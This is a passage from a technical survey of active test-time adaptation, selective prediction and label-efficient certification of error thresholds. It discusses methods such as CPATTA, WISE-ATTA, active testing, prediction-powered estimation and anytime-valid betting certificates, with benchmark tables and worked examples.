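Many systems have to answer inputs as they arrive, before the developer can look through the whole batch. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced a version of test-time adaptation for this case, in which the system may ask for labels as long as the total stays within a budget. The usual update minimizes

λ₁ × loss on the bought labels + λ₂ × a loss that needs no labels, such as entropy

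The aim is accuracy over all inputs, so these methods don't abstain.

In *CPATTA*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use prediction sets to divide the work between people and pseudo-labels. Labeled source examples determine a cut-off t, and the prediction set contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − t. The size of the set is a coarse measure of uncertainty, so they replace it with a smooth one. Each class y gets the value

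σ((t − (1 − p_y)) / κ)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and κ controls how gradual the rise is. The certainty of an input is the average of the K highest values. For each batch, the method then does the following:

1. Answer all the inputs.
2. Send the two or three inputs with the lowest certainty under the current model to a person.
3. Give pseudo-labels to the inputs with the highest certainty under the original model.
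4. Train first on the human labels and then on the pseudo-labels, with a separate learning rate for each.

When a detector signals a new domain, the method temporarily requests more human labels. It also adjusts its prediction sets according to how often they contain the current model's own answer. On two datasets, this rate had a correlation of at least 0.985 with how often the sets contained the true label. But the correlation could be weaker where the model often gives confident wrong answers, because the method counts these as successes.

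Shi and colleagues compared their rule with random selection. Both methods used 300 labels for PACS and VLCS, which mix pictures from different sources, and 3,000 for Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images. The table shows accuracy over all inputs.

| Dataset | During the stream, random labels | During the stream, chosen labels | After adaptation, random labels | After adaptation, chosen labels |
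|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 68.2% | 75.3% | 78.4% | 87.1% |
| VLCS | 55.6% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 32.0% | 34.8% | 41.0% | 44.6% |

The choice of examples clearly mattered in this test. On PACS, however, labeling randomly chosen examples and keeping the rest of the method unchanged still gave slightly higher accuracy than any of the three earlier active methods tested, which reached at most 67.9% during the stream and 77.9% afterwards.

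Shi and colleagues also measured the share of human labels that went to inputs the model had got wrong. On PACS it was 66% for their method and 25% to 54% for the earlier ones. They treat labels on inputs the model had got right as redundant, which makes sense for a system that answers everything. But a selective predictor would already have abstained on many of the uncertain errors, so it would gain more from labels that expose confident errors. A rule that always labels the least certain inputs rarely finds these.

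#### When to ask

Other methods try to use fewer labels. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) requests one label per batch, choosing an input whose prediction is sensitive to small changes in its features. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) also skips whole batches. It counts the low-entropy predictions in each batch and requests a label only if the count is high compared with recent batches. It adjusts this threshold to keep labeling close to the planned rate.

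It may seem odd to buy labels when the model is confident. Huzaifa and colleagues argue that the model can make better use of a correction while its adaptation is going well. Within the batch, they don't label the least certain input. They compare the current model's class probabilities p with those of a slowly changing average of its past versions, p̄, and label the input with the largest

drift = ‖p − p̄‖

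Drift is large when adaptation is changing the model's answer. This can happen on inputs where the model has just become very confident, which a small-margin rule would miss. Choosing examples with large drift might therefore catch some of the confident errors that adaptation creates, though nobody seems to have tested this.

On ImageNet-K, one of several shifted versions of ImageNet, the method's average error was 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches of 64 images. The one-label-per-batch method's error was 58.0%, and *Active Test-Time Adaptation*'s algorithm had an error of 58.2% with three labels per batch. The improvement in accuracy is small, but the method used at most half as many labels as either alternative.

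*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) does not update the model's weights and instead stores the labels it collects as evidence for later inputs. In its test protocol, a label can affect only inputs that arrive after it, so a method gets no credit for an answer that a person supplied.

Shi and colleagues and Huzaifa and colleagues report their streaming results as accuracy or error over all inputs. Neither reports the largest coverage at a fixed error, which Kamath and colleagues measured for question answering in 2020.

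### Language models and question answering

Literature searches found no test of active selective prediction with large language models or on question answering. Recent work covers parts of the problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares two ways to make Qwen3-14B abstain on TriviaQA and NQ-Open: reinforcement learning and a separate model that decides whether to show each answer. It does not address which target questions to label. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) chooses among target inputs, giving more weight to text that the model predicts poorly, but it trains on the text itself, without labels.

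The closest evidence is the Amazon test, where Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from one to five. With 1,000 labels, accuracy over the unlabeled reviews was 65.5%, so a perfect ranking would have allowed 82% coverage at 80% accuracy. ASPEST reached 41% coverage, so ranking was a much larger problem than on SVHN. Coverage rose slowly with more labels, from 38.4% with 500 to 45.8% with 2,000.

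ASPEST would apply directly to multiple-choice questions because they have the fixed list of classes it needs for its averages, margins and pseudo-labels. Free-form answers have no such list, but a developer could sample several answers to each question, group the equivalent ones, and use the difference in size between the two largest groups as the margin. A person would then label the questions whose two largest groups are close in size. A question that the model always answers with the same outdated fact would never get a label, because its margin would be the largest possible.

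## Certifying the threshold with chosen labels

The binomial test assumes a random sample, so a developer can't use it to certify τ with training labels that were chosen another way. ASPEST, for example, selects the inputs with the smallest margins for labeling. The model gets more of those wrong than average, so an error rate measured on them is biased. Chosen labels can still support a certificate if every input had a known chance of being chosen.

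### Weighting by the chance of selection

In World B, the system accepts 300 high-band questions and gets 45 wrong, and accepts 400 medium-band questions and gets 120 wrong, all at the old threshold. Its selective error is therefore 165/700, or 23.6%. Suppose the developer labels 20 random questions from the high band and 80 from the medium band, where the system is less sure. On average, 3 + 24 = 27 of these 100 answers are wrong, which gives a raw error of 27.0%.

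Inverse-probability weighting divides each label by its chance of selection. A high-band question had a chance of 20/300, so its label stands for 15 questions. A medium-band question had a chance of 80/400, so its label stands for 5:

(3 × 15 + 24 × 5) / 700 = 165/700 = 23.6%

Density ratios correct a sample in the same way, but the developer has to estimate them. Here the weights are exact because the developer set each example's probability of being labeled.

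The weighted estimate is right on average, but its standard error in this example is 4.5 points, compared with 4.2 for 100 random labels, because a single error in the high band moves the estimate by 2 points. Concentrating labels on uncertain questions has therefore made the threshold harder to certify. The best division, with 37 labels in the high band and 63 in the medium band, only lowers the standard error to 4.1 points.

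Weighting can't correct the estimate if the rule always labels the smallest margins. If the 100 smallest margins are all in the medium band, those questions were certain to be selected and the other 600 had no chance. About 30 of the 100 labeled answers are wrong, so the raw error is about 30%, but the weighted estimate divides those 30 errors by all 700 questions and gives about 4.3%. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that a weighted estimate falls short by exactly the ignored inputs' contribution to the error, which is 135/700 here. The developer can't correct for that amount without labels from the ignored inputs.

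Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the rule, for example by picking a uniformly random input with probability ε and following the rule otherwise. This removes the bias, but a small ε wastes most of the labels. With ε = 10%, about 10 of 100 labels come from random picks, and those 10 carry about 93% of the total weight.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose labels specifically to measure a fixed model. To measure selective error, the developer fixes τ and applies their method to the N accepted inputs. The developer draws M of them one at a time, without replacement, and computes

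estimated error = (1/M) Σ v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

L_m is 1 if the m-th labeled answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and q_m is the probability of drawing that input from those remaining. With uniform draws, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average. The estimate is unbiased as long as every remaining input has a nonzero probability of being drawn at each step, even if those probabilities depend on earlier labels.

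Kossen and colleagues use a surrogate, a second model that predicts the true labels, to set each input's chance of being drawn. The chance is proportional to the loss that the surrogate expects, which for accuracy is the surrogate's probability that the evaluated model's answer is wrong. The developer may retrain the surrogate on each new label, but the evaluated model has to stay the same.

This rule is of limited use for counting errors. If p_i is the true chance that answer i is wrong, the variance of the estimate depends on Σ p_i/q_i. Random draws have q_i = 1/N, so the sum is N Σ p_i. Drawing in proportion to p_i gives the same sum if every p_i is above zero, because it draws probably correct answers less often but gives them a very large weight when they are wrong. These calculations ignore the small effect of drawing without replacement. Drawing in proportion to the square root of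 p_i minimizes the sum, but in World B it saves only 3.5% of the labels when the score bands are the only information available.

The gains can be larger for other losses. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A few confident mistakes can account for much of this loss, so it helps to look for them.

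Retraining a large surrogate after every label would take a lot of compute, so Berrada and colleagues put a few labeled examples in its prompt and then left it fixed. They tested versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labels. Compared with random labels, chosen labels reduced the squared estimation error by a median of 32%. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so 68 chosen labels would give about the same error as 100 random ones. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for evaluating the 70-billion-parameter model.

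On a set of movie-review sentences, active testing did worse than random labeling when the larger model was its own surrogate. This happened because 75% of the 45 sentences with the highest loss had incorrect labels, and active testing selects high-loss sentences first. Removing a wider set of 136 high-loss sentences fixed the problem. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, active testing still beat random labeling in most settings but not in the hardest ones.

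An unbiased estimate can still be too low in any one sample, so it is not a certificate. Berrada and colleagues estimate its squared error by resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. They acknowledge that the resampling ignores how each draw depends on earlier ones, so it is not guaranteed to converge.

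### Correcting a machine judge

A developer can also have a machine judge, such as another language model, grade every accepted answer and use human labels only to correct its average. The prediction-powered estimate is

estimated error = share of accepted answers that the judge flags + average of (true error − judge's flag) over the labeled answers

Suppose a judge flags 140 of the 700 accepted answers in World B, so the first term is 20%. Of the flagged answers, 120 are wrong, and the judge misses another 45 errors. Among 100 accepted answers chosen at random for labeling, the judge misses 6.4 errors and wrongly flags 2.9 right answers on average, so the correction is 3.6 points and the estimate is 23.6%.

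The labeled answers must be a random sample, and the judge must not have been trained on their labels. The judge can be inaccurate, because the second term removes its bias, but a bad judge increases the number of labels needed. If this judge flagged answers at random at the true error rate, the developer would need twice as many labels as with no judge.

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) applies the correction to chosen labels by dividing each labeled difference by the input's chance of selection. When all inputs have the same chance, this becomes the ordinary prediction-powered estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that these estimators closely resemble augmented inverse-probability weighting, a method from research on missing data.

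The table compares the methods for this judge, assuming its flag is the only information about which answers are wrong. Each row gives the number of labels needed to match the precision of 100 randomly chosen labels.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random labels, no judge | 100 |
| Draws in proportion to the chance of error | 100 |
| Draws in proportion to its square root | 63 |
| Random labels, correcting the judge's flags | 51 |
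| Random labels, correcting the judge's calibrated probabilities | 46 |
| Best chosen labels, correcting the same probabilities | 46 |

Once the estimate uses the judge's probabilities, choosing which answers to label adds almost nothing in this example. It would help more if the judge were nearly certain about some answers and undecided about others.

In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) apply the active-testing weights to the differences between true and predicted losses. They prove that the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of labels grows, which gives approximate confidence intervals. In tests on tabular data and images, these intervals reached their intended reliability with substantially fewer labels than existing methods. Because they rely on a large-sample approximation, they are riskier with 50 labels and a handful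 of errors. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) lists separate work on bias in prediction-powered estimates when labels are few, and a method that uses a language model's stated confidence to decide what people should label.

### Buying labels one at a time

The binomial bound assumes a fixed sample size, so it does not hold if a developer keeps collecting labels until the certificate passes. For example, if the developer checks after 29, 46 and 61 accepted answers and stops as soon as the usual test passes, a threshold with exactly 10% error passes 9.0% of the time instead of at most 5%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) makes the general point that results from adaptive rounds or flexible stopping need more than a fixed-sample bound.

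Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, solve this with a betting game. For a fixed τ, the developer starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that selective error is below the limit α. Each accepted input changes the wealth to

wealth × [1 + λ(α − (B/q) × L)]

Here q is the chance of buying the label, B is 1 if the developer buys it and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 if the answer is wrong. The developer sets the stake λ before seeing the input and keeps it small enough that wealth can never fall below zero. If the true error is at or above α, wealth doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check after every label and certify τ as soon as wealth reaches 20.

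If the developer buys every label and bets as much as possible at a 10% error limit, each right answer multiplies wealth by 1.11. The developer can certify the threshold after 29 right answers in a row, as with the binomial test, but a single error permanently reduces wealth to zero. With half that stake, certification takes 56 right answers in a row. Each error then halves the wealth, and recovering the loss takes another 13 right answers.

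Xu and colleagues also subtract a predicted loss r̂ from each outcome, as in the prediction-powered estimate, so the term in the inner parentheses becomes

α − r̂ − (B/q) × (L − r̂)

Bad predictions slow the growth of wealth but do not invalidate the certificate. The best probability of labeling an answer is proportional to the standard deviation of its loss, which is √[p(1 − p)] if the answer has probability p of being wrong. The developer should therefore most often label answers with a 50% chance of error, and rarely label those that are almost certainly wrong.

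The method assumes that every input comes from the same distribution and has at least some fixed chance of being labeled. Xu and colleagues designed it for prediction sets, whose error never rises as the sets grow. Selective error may not move in one direction as τ changes, so a developer should fix τ beforehand or use fixed-sequence testing.

In experiments on simulated data and ImageNet, Xu and colleagues labeled about 30% of inputs and allowed 10% error. For the same number of labels, labeling the inputs their method chose gave tighter prediction sets than labeling every input or a random 30%. The error exceeded the 10% limit at some point in fewer than 5% of trials. They plot the savings in labels but don't state an overall percentage.

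However, certifying a 10% error limit takes at least 29 correct answers, no matter how the developer chooses which answers to label. If errors are spread randomly among accepted answers, chosen answers are as likely to be all correct as random ones, so the developer can certify with fewer than 29 only by also trusting the judge. Better choices save labels only when the sample contains some errors or the true error rate is close to the limit.

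If the target domain keeps changing, the assumption of a single distribution fails. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* instead certifies the error in a window of recent inputs. It uses signs of drift and the remaining budget to decide how many labels to buy, but samples the inputs to label uniformly from the window, which is the main condition for its certificate to hold.

### One budget for training and certification

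Training the model on chosen labels adds a second bias. A network that memorizes 100 labels makes no errors on them, so a binomial test would put its error rate at no more than 3%, even if it errs far more often on other inputs. Inverse-probability weights don't remove this bias, because they correct only for how the developer chose the inputs.

Choosing hard inputs makes the error look too high, while training on them makes it look too low. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that these two biases can partly cancel. We can't tell from the labels how much they have canceled, so an error bound can't rely on the cancellation.

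The simplest solution is to split the budget. The developer chooses and buys the training labels, freezes f, g and τ, then spends the rest of the budget labeling a random sample of the inputs that the system accepts. When the budget is large, holding back 100 labels reduces coverage only slightly. In the house-number experiment, ASPEST's coverage was already 89.2% with 500 labels, so a developer with 600 would probably lose only a few points by keeping 100 for certification. Deciding how many to hold back is much harder with only 100 labels in total.

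Keeping too few labels for the test also makes it more likely to reject a threshold that meets the limit. With 100 accepted answers and a 10% limit, a threshold whose true selective error is 2% passes the binomial test 95% of the time, but one at 4% passes only 63% of the time and one at 8% only 9%. The developer therefore has to pick a stricter τ than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing.

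With sequential methods, the labels that certify f can also train the surrogate, the predicted losses and the rule for choosing the next label, because the developer fixes all three before seeing each new label. They can't train f itself. A developer could test the current f on each label before training on it, but this would measure a series of past models, not the one the developer deploys.

### Learning and accepting by turns

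Companies that label large datasets face the same division. In threshold-based auto-labeling, people label part of a dataset and a model labels the rest wherever it is confident enough. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyze a procedure inspired by commercial systems:

1. Buy labels for a random validation set, and for a separate random set to start training.
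2. Train a model on the training labels.
3. Find the lowest threshold at which the error on the validation set, plus a safety margin, is within the limit.
4. Accept the model's labels above that threshold. Remove those inputs from the pool, and remove the validation examples that also score above it.
5. Buy more training labels, chosen at random from the remaining inputs with the smallest margins, and return to step 2.

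Removing validation examples in step 4 keeps the validation set representative of the inputs that remain. The chosen labels never enter it.

Because each round can use a different model, the procedure can label more than any one of its models could. Vishwakarma and colleagues show this with two classes arranged in concentric circles. A straight line gets about half the points wrong, and one line with a confidence threshold can label only about 25% of them within a 1% error limit. By drawing a new line for the remaining points each round, the procedure labels nearly all the points within the limit. To answer later inputs this way, a developer would have to keep every round's model and threshold.

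Their results also show how much the division of labels can matter. The table compares two ways to divide the same number of labels on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 image classes, with a 10% error limit. Each cell gives the share of the pool that the model labeled and the error among those labels.

| Total labels | 10,000 for validation, the rest for training | 10,000 for training, the rest for validation |
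|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 17.5%, 9.2% error | 0% |
| 14,000 | 25.0%, 9.3% error | 0.5%, 10.5% error |
| 16,000 | 28.1%, 9.1% error | 10.2%, 10.6% error |
| 18,000 | 30.9%, 9.2% error | 25.8%, 9.9% error |

For every total number of labels, putting more of them into validation gave higher coverage. The effect is probably unusually strong here because the researchers set a separate threshold for each class, and 2,000 validation labels provide only 10 per class. On two-class movie reviews, with a 5% limit and 1,000 validation labels, the model labeled about 73% of the pool whether it had 200 or 1,000 training labels.

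The safety margin was necessary. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 10,000 labels of each kind, it reduced error from 13.4% to 9.0% and coverage from 43.8% to 32.2%.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove a bound on this procedure's error, though Huang and colleagues object that the procedure has no theoretical guarantee. The bound is too loose to certify anything at these sizes. With ten rounds, 1,000 validation labels per round, and half of the remaining inputs accepted each time, one term alone exceeds 100%.

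Huang and colleagues' own method, the batch rule described earlier, does have a guarantee, but it keeps the model fixed instead of learning by turns. With 1,000 calibration labels and a 10% error limit, it accepted 38.3% of Qwen3-32B's answers to a set of medical questions, with an average error of 9.9%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, which aims for a high-probability guarantee, accepted 15.7% with 4.6% error. Part of the difference is due to the stronger guarantee. Because its average error was so close to the limit, Huang and colleagues' method must often have exceeded 10% in individual runs.

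*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) limits the error of the whole finished dataset, including human labels. If people label half of the inputs perfectly, a 5% limit on the dataset allows 10% of the machine labels to be wrong, so the guarantee does not limit selective error to 5%.

To keep a usable guarantee while learning in rounds, a developer could freeze the model in each round and run a binomial test on fresh random labels. With five rounds, each test can be allowed a 1% chance of failure, for 5% overall. Certifying a 10% error limit then takes at least 44 correct answers in a row per round, or 220 in total, compared with 29 for a single test at 5%. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that active testing could reduce the labels needed for validation, but did not try it.
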